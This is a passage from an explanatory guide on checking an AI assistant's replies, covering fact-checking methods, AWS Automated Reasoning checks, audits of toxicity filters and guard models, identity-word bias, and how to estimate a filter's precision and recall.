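A checker that is given no source can rely on its own knowledge or search the web. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Standard models that relied on memory had F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3, averaged over the six ratings. Extra reasoning helped little. Web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were available online.

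When the team searched a database of PolitiFact summaries and gave the results to the models, the scores rose sharply, to 0.90 for GPT-4o. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so a model that received the right summary could copy the verdict. The experiment is therefore better evidence that finding an existing fact-check helps than that the models can judge a new claim. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may score higher without the summaries.

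Newer models still often disagree. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, published by a fact-checking platform, compared five leading models' ratings of 1,000 user-submitted claims. At least two models disagreed on 63% of the claims. Some of these disagreements may be small, since the models used a five-point scale from true to false.

A web search would be a poor substitute for the railway's own terms because it might return an old version or another railway's rules. It is more useful for general questions on which the railway has no document, such as whether a museum near the station opens on Mondays.

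A checker can also ask the same model the same question several times. If the model knows the answer, its replies should agree. If it is making something up, they are more likely to differ. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, measures how consistent the repeated replies are. Semantic entropy first groups replies with the same meaning, so that "14 days" and "two weeks" count as one answer, and then calculates

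H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of replies in each group. If nine of ten replies give 14 days and one gives 30, H is about 0.47. If the replies split four, three and three between different deadlines, H is about 1.57, which suggests that the model is guessing. But if all ten give 30 days, H is zero, even though every reply is wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes semantic entropy as detecting only some hallucinations.

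The evidence on these methods is mixed. *BEACON* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports AUROCs of only 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for an approximation of SelfCheckGPT. SelfCheckGPT did much better in a test, described below, of answers about policy documents. Both methods need several model calls for each question, which *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) identifies as their main drawback.

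### Checking answers with formal logic

Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks turn a policy document into logical rules and test whether an answer follows from them. For the railway's refund terms, a language model might create three variables: whether the customer cancelled before departure, how many days have passed since then, and whether she can claim a refund. The rule would be that she can claim if and only if she cancelled before departure and no more than 14 days have passed.

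When the assistant answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion, using the same variables. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, then compares them with the rule:

| Reply | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You cancelled before departure, 10 days ago, so you can claim." | Valid | The conclusion must be true. |
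| "You cancelled 20 days ago, but you can still claim." | Invalid | The conclusion must be false. |
| "You cancelled 10 days ago, so you can claim." | Satisfiable | It is true only if she cancelled before departure. |

The solver can prove the first conclusion by showing that its negation contradicts the rule and the premises. For the third reply, it returns one scenario where the answer is true and another where it is false. The assistant can use these scenarios to add the missing condition.

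The translation is the weak point, because language models do it and they make mistakes. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains that the system translates each answer three times and uses the solver to compare the results. By default, it gives a verdict only if all three translations agree in meaning. Otherwise, it reports that the translation is ambiguous.

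The solver can find exceptions that a language model misses. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season. A chatbot replies that this is not enough, since her ticket would cost $35.75 after a 40% discount, a $10 processing fee and tax. But she can afford the visit if she buys 15 of the park's reduced-price credits, which bring the total to $35.34 even though using them lowers her discount to 25%. Automated Reasoning checks returned "satisfiable" and described both scenarios. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both now old models, wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer.

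The extracted rules can also be wrong. Under Ryanair's refund policy, passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but the policy later lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to let board. The system extracted a rule from each part but did not make the second an exception to the first. The two rules therefore conflicted for a passenger who was refused boarding on a flight that operated, and the system reported her situation as logically impossible, although the answer it was checking was correct.

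An and colleagues spent several hours correcting the rules for this policy. Before the corrections, the system approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. Afterwards it approved 20 correct answers and no wrong ones. The team had not used about a third of the test cases to make the corrections. In June 2026 AWS added tools that automate some of this work. AWS acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the results depend on how well the policy is defined.

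AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists several other limits. The checks support only US English and need a complete reply, so they do not work with streaming. They cover only what the policy's variables can express. For example, a student might write that she can submit her homework late because she has a fake doctor's note. The system may find her statement valid if the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine. The railway's rule has no variable for the fee, so a valid finding about the deadline would not show whether "The fee is €10" is true.

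The checks also return findings without blocking anything. The railway's developers have to write the code that determines whether the application sends the reply, rewrites it or asks the customer for more information. If they forget, a reply that the solver has proved false will still reach the customer.

### What AWS's "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced in August 2025 that the checks were generally available, but did not define "verification accuracy". Amazon repeated the 99% figure in February 2026 in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), again without defining the term.

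The figure probably refers to what the system's developers call soundness, the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) reported soundness above 99% in the first version of the paper by An and colleagues. An and colleagues tested the system three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents. Of the 1,689 decisions, 10 were wrong approvals, so soundness was 99.4%.

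A check that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. Automated Reasoning checks approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. Their accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42.4%. Other methods in the same test approved many more correct answers, but also more wrong ones:

| Method | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Accuracy |
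|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 14.9% | 1.8% | 42.4% |
| Language-model judge, three verdicts that must agree | 32.4% | 5.4% | 52.9% |
| MiniCheck | 84.4% | 34.9% | 78.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 86.3% | 21.1% | 83.8% |

An and colleagues defend the low approval rate by arguing that, in a regulated industry, approving a wrong answer can do far more harm than sending a correct one to a person. The error weights from the previous section show when this argument works. If approving a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as holding back a correct one, Automated Reasoning checks do the least total harm of these four methods. If it is only five times as bad, SelfCheckGPT does. However, a third of the answers in the test were wrong, and holding back so many correct ones would be harder to justify if a smaller share of the railway's answers were wrong.

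The team made most of the test's wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition, so they may differ from real mistakes. The team also used the extracted rules without correcting them by hand. Corrections might have improved the results, as they did for Ryanair's policy.

An application can raise the approval rate by letting the model revise its answer. In a test on policies from six businesses, the share of answers that the system found valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. But the same system gave the feedback and judged the revised answers, so some of the newly approved answers may still be wrong. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so four checks, one at the start and one after each revision, would take 20 to 60 seconds, plus the time spent rewriting.

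## What toxicity filters miss and what they wrongly block

Toxicity filters, like fact checks, make errors in both directions. They often miss hostility expressed politely, and they flag harmless text that contains words common in abuse.

### An audit of five moderation APIs

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial services with more than five million queries between March and August 2024: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation API and Perspective API.

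The texts came from four public datasets. Civil Comments (longer comments) and HateXplain (short posts) contain mostly explicit hate, such as slurs and threats. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which demeans a group through stereotypes, irony or hints. One ToxiGen text, for instance, ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without naming a race. Each cell gives the share of hateful texts that the service missed, followed by the share of acceptable texts that it wrongly flagged:

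| Service | Civil Comments (explicit) | HateXplain (explicit) | SBIC (implicit) | ToxiGen (implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% / 7.5% | 20% / 44.2% | 25.1% / 12.9% | 51.9% / 7.2% |
| Google | 1.8% / 58.4% | 4% / 76.8% | 22.4% / 50.3% | 35.5% / 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% / 20.4% | 10.3% / 61.2% | 42% / 32% | 63.9% / 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% / 17.1% | 8.9% / 41.1% | 53.4% / 9% | – |
| Perspective | 20.9% / 3.3% | 20.6% / 42.3% | 55% / 21.8% | 75.4% / 1.2% |

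The table omits OpenAI's ToxiGen result because the published miss rate does not fit the published accuracy.

All the services missed more implicit than explicit hate. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts but wrongly flagged almost none of the acceptable ones. Google's service missed very little explicit hate, but it wrongly flagged more than half of the acceptable texts on three of the four datasets.

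Perspective did well on data from its own maker, as it had in OpenAI's earlier comparison. Its AUROC on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, was 0.972, in line with Jigsaw's documentation. On the other datasets it was only 0.702 to 0.829.

Errors also varied by the group a text was about. Google flagged 385 of the audit's 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 acceptable ones. Most services also missed a lot of hate against disabled people. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) found a similar gap in AutoMod, the streaming platform Twitch's filter. AutoMod flagged only 22% of hateful content at its strictest setting, and on some datasets it missed 98% of the hate aimed at mentally disabled people.

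### How identity words affect the score

These differences could arise without bias if the texts about one group are harder to judge. The audit team therefore changed only the identity word in each sentence, so a sentence about a gay man could become one about a straight man. They used 34 word pairs in about 25,700 pairs of template sentences and 9,200 pairs based on HateXplain.

The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, compared with the word for the dominant group. That is enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.40 to 0.64, past a threshold of 0.5. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores on every service. Amazon had the strongest bias overall, mainly against words for Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI had the least. But in most tests, words for Latin American people scored lower than "white", which could make hate against them easier to miss.

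The team then examined the services' mistakes word by word. They hid different combinations of words in a text, had the service score each version, and calculated each word's average contribution. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" often pushed acceptable texts towards a hate verdict, while positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" pushed hateful texts towards an acceptable one.

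The likely cause is the training data, where words for frequently attacked groups appear in a lot of abuse. A classifier can therefore get many training examples right by treating the word itself as a sign of abuse. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing the team's identity words for marginalised groups were labelled "hate speech". A classifier that learns this shortcut will flag some neutral mentions of a group, and it has less evidence for detecting hateful text that avoids the usual words.

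Jigsaw had found the problem in its own classifier years earlier. According to Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 paper on Perspective's closure, the classifier rated "I am a gay man" as toxic in Jigsaw's early tests. Jigsaw published the result and ran a public competition to reduce such errors, which few commercial providers have done.

Two members of the audit team also read 928 wrongly flagged texts and 1,086 missed ones from ToxiGen and HateXplain, and sorted them by the apparent reason for the mistake. The ranges show how the shares differed between services:

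| Mistake | Kind of text | Share of the service's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | Descriptive statement | 9% to 35% |
| Wrongly flagged | Neutral sentence with an identity word | 6% to 27% |
| Wrongly flagged | Counter-speech, which argues against hate | 6% to 9% |
| Wrongly flagged | Reclaimed slur, which a group uses for itself | 0% to 10% |
| Missed | Implicit hate | 19% to 28% |
| Missed | Unfamiliar name for the targeted group | 8% to 15% |
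| Missed | Hateful text with positive words | 4% to 9% |

A filter with these weaknesses might block a customer's message such as "Your conductor said that Jews should sit elsewhere, and I want to complain" and pass a reply such as "Travellers from your part of the world often struggle with queues."

### Newer filters

Several services in the audit have changed or are about to close. OpenAI released omni-moderation a month after the tests ended, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety is a different service from the one in the audit. Perspective API is closing and will not directly support users in moving to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

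Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several newer filters on their benchmark *POLY-GUARD*, also known as GuardSet-X. They collected more than 150 safety policies from eight domains, such as social media, finance and human resources, and had language models write texts that broke specific rules. For each unsafe text they made a safe one on the same topic, so a filter that reacts only to the topic would flag both.

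The table gives the recall of six of the 19 guards they tested. Each range covers the benchmark's subdivisions of the domain:

| Guard | Social media | Human resources |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's older text-moderation | 6% to 7% | 1% to 2% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 14% to 18% | 3% to 6% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 11% to 13% | 0% to 3% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 28% to 50% | 40% to 43% |
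| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 85% to 88% | 67% to 72% |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 82% to 87% | 87% to 89% |

Omni-moderation caught at least twice as much as its predecessor but still missed more than four fifths of the unsafe social media texts. Much of this shortfall comes from a difference in scope, since the social media policies also ban things like pretending to be someone else, which none of OpenAI's thirteen categories covers. On Instagram's rules, the guards had an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and only 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. A deployer should therefore compare the filter's categories with its own policy, rule by rule, rather than take low recall on this benchmark to mean that the filter misses most insults.

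The guards with the highest recall also flagged many safe texts. Half of the benchmark's texts are safe, so the published scores imply that WildGuard flagged roughly 40% of the safe messaging texts and Granite Guardian 3B nearly half. Many of these texts mention sensitive subjects, so a railway's ordinary message traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms.

Kang and colleagues also report that the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion-parameter version (0.485 against 0.423). They take this as evidence that small guards can be more effective. But the small model's scores imply a precision of about 50% in nearly every domain, which is what flagging texts at random would give on a test where half the texts are unsafe.

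A new version of a guard can also get worse at a task the old one did well. On the Instagram rules, Llama Guard's average F1 rose from 0.294 in its first version to 0.605 in its fourth, but its F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth.

Omni-moderation did better in another test, but its score was still modest. *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026) combined existing collections of harmful prompts, hate speech, stereotypes and other unsafe text into one benchmark. On prompts, omni-moderation had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 0.64 and Llama Guard 3 had 0.61. The team's own model reached 0.83, but they had trained it on data from the same benchmark.

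Filters miss more abuse when people try to evade them. Kang and colleagues found that most of the best guards they tested often failed against text designed to fool them.

### Filters that disagree with each other

The railway cannot assume that another vendor would give the same verdicts. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective API, and the general-purpose models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The two University of Pennsylvania researchers used a program to generate 1.3 million test sentences, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. Each sentence combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, and some sentences also called for the group to be excluded or harmed.

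Because the program produced every combination, the researchers could see how changing only the group affected the verdict. The systems agreed with each other more about groups defined by race, gender and sexual orientation than about those defined by education, class or interests. Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to flag a sentence as hate speech, while GPT-4o and Perspective were more measured.

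A small share of the sentences were neutral or positive, including some that used a slur in a compliment, such as "All [slur] are great people." Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service still treated the slur as harmful, while the other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. A deployer could reasonably want either result. A railway would probably never allow its assistant to write such a sentence, but a forum run by members of the group the slur refers to might.

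These sentences are much simpler than real messages, and some of the models are now old. The test is good evidence that the systems differ in what they flag as toxic, but it does not show which system is right most often.

Safety training might help a general-purpose model judge toxicity, or it might make the model flag too much by teaching it to avoid offensive subjects. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared safety-trained models with "uncensored" ones, which have minimal safety training, on explicit and implicit hate speech. The safety-trained models were right 69.0% of the time and the uncensored ones 64.1%. The uncensored models also changed their judgements more when given political personas.

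Selvaganapathy and Nasim compared the models as people deploy them, so other differences between the models may explain part of the gap. Both kinds had trouble with irony, such as "Congratulations on finding the refund button at last." They were also overconfident, so the railway should not use a model's stated confidence to decide which replies go to its staff.

A newer model did better on text written by language models, which is what an output check examines. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, had GPT-5-mini judge more than 7,800 model-written texts that people had already labelled, and it agreed with the human labels on 86.4% of them. Its most common mistake was flagging text that people considered acceptable, which it did 748 times. It missed hate 270 times.

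The gaps between groups remained. GPT-5-mini's F1 was 0.959 for texts about Christians and 0.915 for texts about men, but 0.761 for texts about Black people and 0.754 for texts about Asian people. Base rates may differ between groups, so the gaps may not reflect bias alone, but they show that an average can hide weak results for some groups.

### Languages and dialects

A filter that works in English may barely work in another language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which Perspective gave an English insult a score of 0.97 and the same insult in Hindi 0.10. At almost any threshold, a deployer would have blocked only the English insult. They also cite a 2025 study in which Perspective overestimated toxicity, rating German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

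Omni-moderation improves on its predecessor in languages other than English, but it may still work less well in Hindi than in English, and a deployer may have trouble finding independent evidence. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 27 safety benchmarks and found that only seven focused on languages with few digital resources. In a wider set of 37 benchmarks, only eight used text written entirely by native authors. Most of the others mixed native text with translated or machine-written examples, which may not contain the insults that people use.

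Many benchmarks also report only an average across languages. If a filter catches 90% of abuse in nine languages and 20% in a tenth, its average is still 83%. Mustafa and Wu recommend reporting results for each language separately and testing for over-blocking as well as misses.

Language models also tend to be less safe in languages with fewer resources. Mustafa and Wu cite a 2025 benchmark in which safety performance fell from about 56% in Chinese to 46% in Swahili. So a deployer may most need an output check in the languages where that check has been tested least.

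Similar problems affect English dialects. In the sample that the 2025 audit team read, dialect accounted for 7% of the texts that OpenAI's and Amazon's services wrongly flagged, and 1% of those that Google's did. These shares do not measure how often the services flagged harmless text in a dialect, because they also depend on how much dialect text the datasets contained. For the railway, the main danger is that an input check will block customers whose way of writing the classifier associates with abuse.

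### Long texts and conversations

Some services do not check the whole text. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation. It would have left more than two thirds of a 1,600-character reply from the railway's assistant unchecked.

In its documentation at the time of the 2025 audit, OpenAI advised developers to split long texts into pieces of less than 2,000 characters for better accuracy, but did not explain what to do if the API flagged one piece and passed another. If the railway blocked a reply whenever any piece exceeded the threshold, false alarms would accumulate as they do in streaming. Splitting can also separate a threat from the sentence that reveals its target.

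Guards can perform better with more context. Kang and colleagues tested guards on single statements and instructions, and on conversations in which the user's intent gradually emerges. After excluding five very weak guards, they found that 13 of 14 had a higher F1 on conversations about cybersecurity, and 12 of 14 on conversations about programming. The average gain was more than 5%.

The result makes sense, because a question like "When does the night guard leave the platform?" is harmless alone but alarming after a threat against the guard. It may not apply to insults, which often need no context. The experiment also compared conversations with single texts, so it does not show how many messages a guard model can handle before its accuracy falls. The railway could send the last few messages along with the newest one and check whether this improves results on its own conversations.

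### When harm depends on who is speaking

Members of a group sometimes use a slur for themselves to express pride or friendship. The same words can be an insult when an outsider uses them, and it may be impossible to tell from the text alone which is meant.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested filters on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs: the n-word, a slur for gay men, or a slur for women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and they judged by majority vote that about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense.

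The researchers tested omni-moderation, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma, four general-purpose models, and Perspective as an older baseline. They measured each system's agreement with the majority label using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Overall, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero.

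WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its accuracy was 37%, compared with 59% for simply labeling every post as reclaimed. However, WildGuard is designed to check requests to a language model, not social media posts.

Omni-moderation often gave high hate or harassment scores to posts that used reclaimed slurs, and it gave scores near zero to some derogatory uses of the slur for women. Chance and Chang also report written explanations from omni-moderation, but OpenAI's API returns only flags and scores, so the scores are safer evidence than the explanations.

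The comparison was somewhat unfair to the systems because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic instructions to the general-purpose models did not mention this. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from missing information rather than poor judgement. But a filter on a real website usually lacks this information too.

This problem mainly affects the railway's input check, because a customer may use a slur to describe herself, but the assistant belongs to none of these groups.

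### Disputed labels, thresholds and missing policies

These tests may exaggerate the errors, because people disagree about what counts as hate. When the audit team read the texts that OpenAI's service had supposedly flagged by mistake, they judged 10% to be hateful and were unsure about another 13%. They also read the texts that Perspective had supposedly missed, and judged 11% not to be hateful and were unsure about another 12%.

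Removing all the disputed texts would reduce the error rates only a little. If the same shares applied to ToxiGen alone, Perspective's miss rate would fall from 75% to about 70%. OpenAI's false positive rate on HateXplain would fall from 41% to about 35%. Disputed labels therefore cannot explain most of these errors, although they could easily change which of two services with similar results ranks higher.

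A stronger defence of the filters is that some errors may come from the choice of threshold. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts despite an AUROC of 0.829, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them, but with more false alarms. The audit team concluded that threshold settings may have contributed to the errors and asked vendors for better guidance.

A better threshold would not have helped every service. Google's AUROC on HateXplain was 0.522, close to guessing, so no threshold could have separated hateful posts from the others well. Thresholds also can't explain the results of the identity-word test, which compared the scores themselves. A deployer who lowers the threshold to catch more implicit hate will also flag more neutral sentences that score too high because they mention gay people.

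Some filters also do better when the deployer supplies a policy. Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation, and the model's F1 for identifying reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the new sentence lowered scores for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that ShieldGemma became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart.

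Including definitions in the prompt improved F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but reduced it for Llama 3 and WildChat. The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their judgements. The models repeated words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", even when explaining why a post was derogatory.

The researchers could not add such a definition to Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard in this test. If either model wrongly blocks reclaimed slurs, the deployer has to work around it. Chance and Chang suggest automating decisions only in categories where the speaker's identity does not matter, and sending the rest to people. For example, the railway could automatically block threats in its assistant's replies but let staff decide whether a customer's use of a slur is abuse.

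## Testing a filter and keeping it accurate over time

Published audits use other people's texts, so they cannot give a filter's error rates on the railway's own traffic. To measure those rates, people have to label a sample of that traffic. In the earlier example of a service that sends 1,000,000 replies a day, we assumed that the lower threshold catches 90% of toxic replies. In practice the developers would not know this figure, because it depends on how many toxic replies the filter lets through, and nobody normally reads those.

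### Estimating precision and recall

Precision is fairly easy to measure. At the lower threshold, the service's filter flags 14,450 replies a day. If the developers label 500 of these at random and find 156 toxic ones, precision is about 31%. The 95% interval runs from 27% to 35%, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value about 95% of the time. The application has to keep a copy of every reply it blocks so that the developers can sample and label them.

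Recall is harder, as Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, explain, because someone has to look for rare misses among the replies that the filter passed. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the developers have labelled all 14,450 flagged replies and found 4,500 toxic ones. They then label 2,000 random replies from the 985,550 unflagged ones and find 4 that are toxic:

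| | Fewest misses | Best estimate | Most misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic share of unflagged replies | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.51% |
| Misses a day | 540 | 1,970 | 5,040 |
| Recall | 89% | 70% | 47% |

The outer columns are the ends of the 95% interval, calculated before rounding. Recall is 4,500 divided by the sum of 4,500 and the misses, so the best estimate is 70%, well below the assumed 90%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because if recall were 90%, a sample of 2,000 would contain about one toxic reply on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time.

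If the developers had labelled only a sample of the flagged replies, the figure of 4,500 would be uncertain too. Wei and colleagues suggest bootstrapping in this case. A program draws new samples from the labelled replies thousands of times, calculates recall for each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

A range of 47% to 89% is too wide for most decisions. To estimate the miss rate to within 20% of its true value, the developers would have to label about 48,000 unflagged replies, which would take 800 hours at one minute per reply.

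Stratified sampling can reduce this work. The developers sort the unflagged replies into groups by a classifier's score, label a sample from each group, and weight each result by the group's size. For example, they might label 1,000 of the 100,000 highest-scoring replies and 1,000 of the other 885,550. If they find 11 toxic replies in the high-scoring sample and 1 in the other, the groups contain about 1,100 and 886 misses, or 1,986 in total. Without the weights, 12 toxic replies in 2,000 would give an estimate of about 5,900.

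A poor classifier makes stratified sampling less efficient but does not bias the estimate, because people still assign the labels. In a simulation by Wei and colleagues, the best version halved the number of labels needed. The reduction is smaller when many misses have low scores. In the example, a single toxic reply in the low-scoring sample accounts for nearly half of the estimated misses.

Labelling mistakes matter a lot when toxic replies are this rare. If a labeller wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 acceptable replies as toxic, a sample of 2,000 will contain about two such errors, half as many as the four misses in the example. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss.

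A filter can have high overall accuracy and still miss most toxic comments. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but does not define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue that it should mean precision and recall. To show why, they built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

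### Categories, languages and a separate test set

Even if overall recall is 70%, it could be much lower for threats or for replies in German. Checking this takes more labels. If 5% of the service's replies are in German, a random sample of 2,000 unflagged replies will contain only about 100 German ones. Even if none of those 100 were toxic, the result would be consistent with a true share of up to 3.6%, 18 times the overall estimate. The developers should draw a separate sample for each important language. For a rare category such as threats, they can label extra replies with relatively high threat scores and weight the results as before.

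Developers should choose the threshold on one set of labelled replies and report its results on another. If they try 20 thresholds on the same set, the best result will probably be partly due to chance, and that threshold will probably do worse on new replies. Editing a written policy after reading the filter's mistakes has the same effect, so the final test needs replies that nobody used for editing. Replies from the same conversation should stay in the same set, because near-copies in both sets would make the final test too easy.

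### Reading public benchmarks

Benchmarks can help the railway choose a few filters to test on its own replies, but it should first check what kind of text each benchmark contains. In 2026 Artificial Analysis compared guard models and moderation services in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. All 7,232 texts were users' prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. The results are therefore useful for choosing an input check but of little use for choosing an output check, which has to judge the model's replies.

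Filters can score much higher on prompts than on replies. On WildGuardTest, which has labels for both, Lenin and colleagues report an F1 of 95.9% for their input guard on prompts and 71.9% for their output guard of the same size on replies. Part of the gap may be because most of the replies in WildGuardTest are safe, which tends to lower F1.

Similarly, the speeds that Artificial Analysis measured may not match what the railway would see. Artificial Analysis sent one request at a time, ran most of the guards on its own powerful processors, and reached OpenAI's service over the internet. The railway's delays would depend on its own hardware and on how many customers write at once.

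The next thing to look at is where the labels come from. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guards on 79,331 English prompts, 54.7% of them unsafe. The last column of the table follows from their published recall and precision:

| Guard | Parameters | Recall | Precision | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4B | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
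| Nemotron Safety | 8B | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
| MD-Judge | 7B | 70.9% | 73.2% | 31% |
| Granite Guardian | 8B | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25% |
| DynaGuard | 8B | 66.6% | 77.2% | 24% |
| DuoGuard | 0.5B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 24% |
| EthicalEye | 270M | 60.3% | 67.1% | 36% |
| PoliteGuard | 110M | 58.7% | 56.9% | 54% |
| GuardReasoner | 3B | 51.1% | 74.0% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
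| Llama Guard | 12B | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT | 110M | 15.8% | 65.4% | 10% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider misses worse than false alarms. But a filter that flagged every prompt would come first in this ranking, with 100% recall. Its precision would be 54.7% and its F1 would be 70.7%, higher than that of eight of the 14 guards.

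Qwen Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or controversial, and it ranked first because Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, recall would have fallen from 84.0% to 46.8%, precision would have risen from 68.8% to 89.1%, and Qwen Guard would have ranked tenth. Anyone deploying Qwen Guard also has to decide whether to treat "controversial" as safe or unsafe.

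About 85% of the prompts, including all the safe ones, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. Harsh and colleagues labeled these using Perspective API rather than human annotators, counting a prompt as unsafe if any of seven Perspective scores exceeded 0.5. For most of the prompts, the benchmark therefore measures how well a guard agrees with Perspective.

The 0.5 cut-off also affects the results, even though Qwen Guard's verdicts stay the same whichever cut-off is used. With a cut-off of 0.3, 90.6% of the prompts would count as unsafe and Qwen Guard's precision would be 96.5%. With a cut-off of 0.7, only 24.5% would count as unsafe and its precision would be 33.8%.

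Harsh and colleagues conclude that larger guards are not safer because size and recall were only weakly correlated (0.21). But they compared 14 guards that also differed in training and policy, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of model size. The result for gpt-oss-safeguard depends on the policy it was given, so it may do better with the railway's own policy.

### Safety-Flag and its calibration fix

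Two filters with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. In July 2026 Hu, in *Safety-Flag*, combined about 200 texts from each of seven existing benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and asked general-purpose models whether to flag each one. The table shows seven of the models:

| Model | Accuracy | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
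| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% | Not available |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts, including one in which someone describes coming out to their parents as freeing. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones, including "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools."

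Hu also tested four dedicated guards. Each flagged fewer harmless texts than the general-purpose models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains many of its misses.

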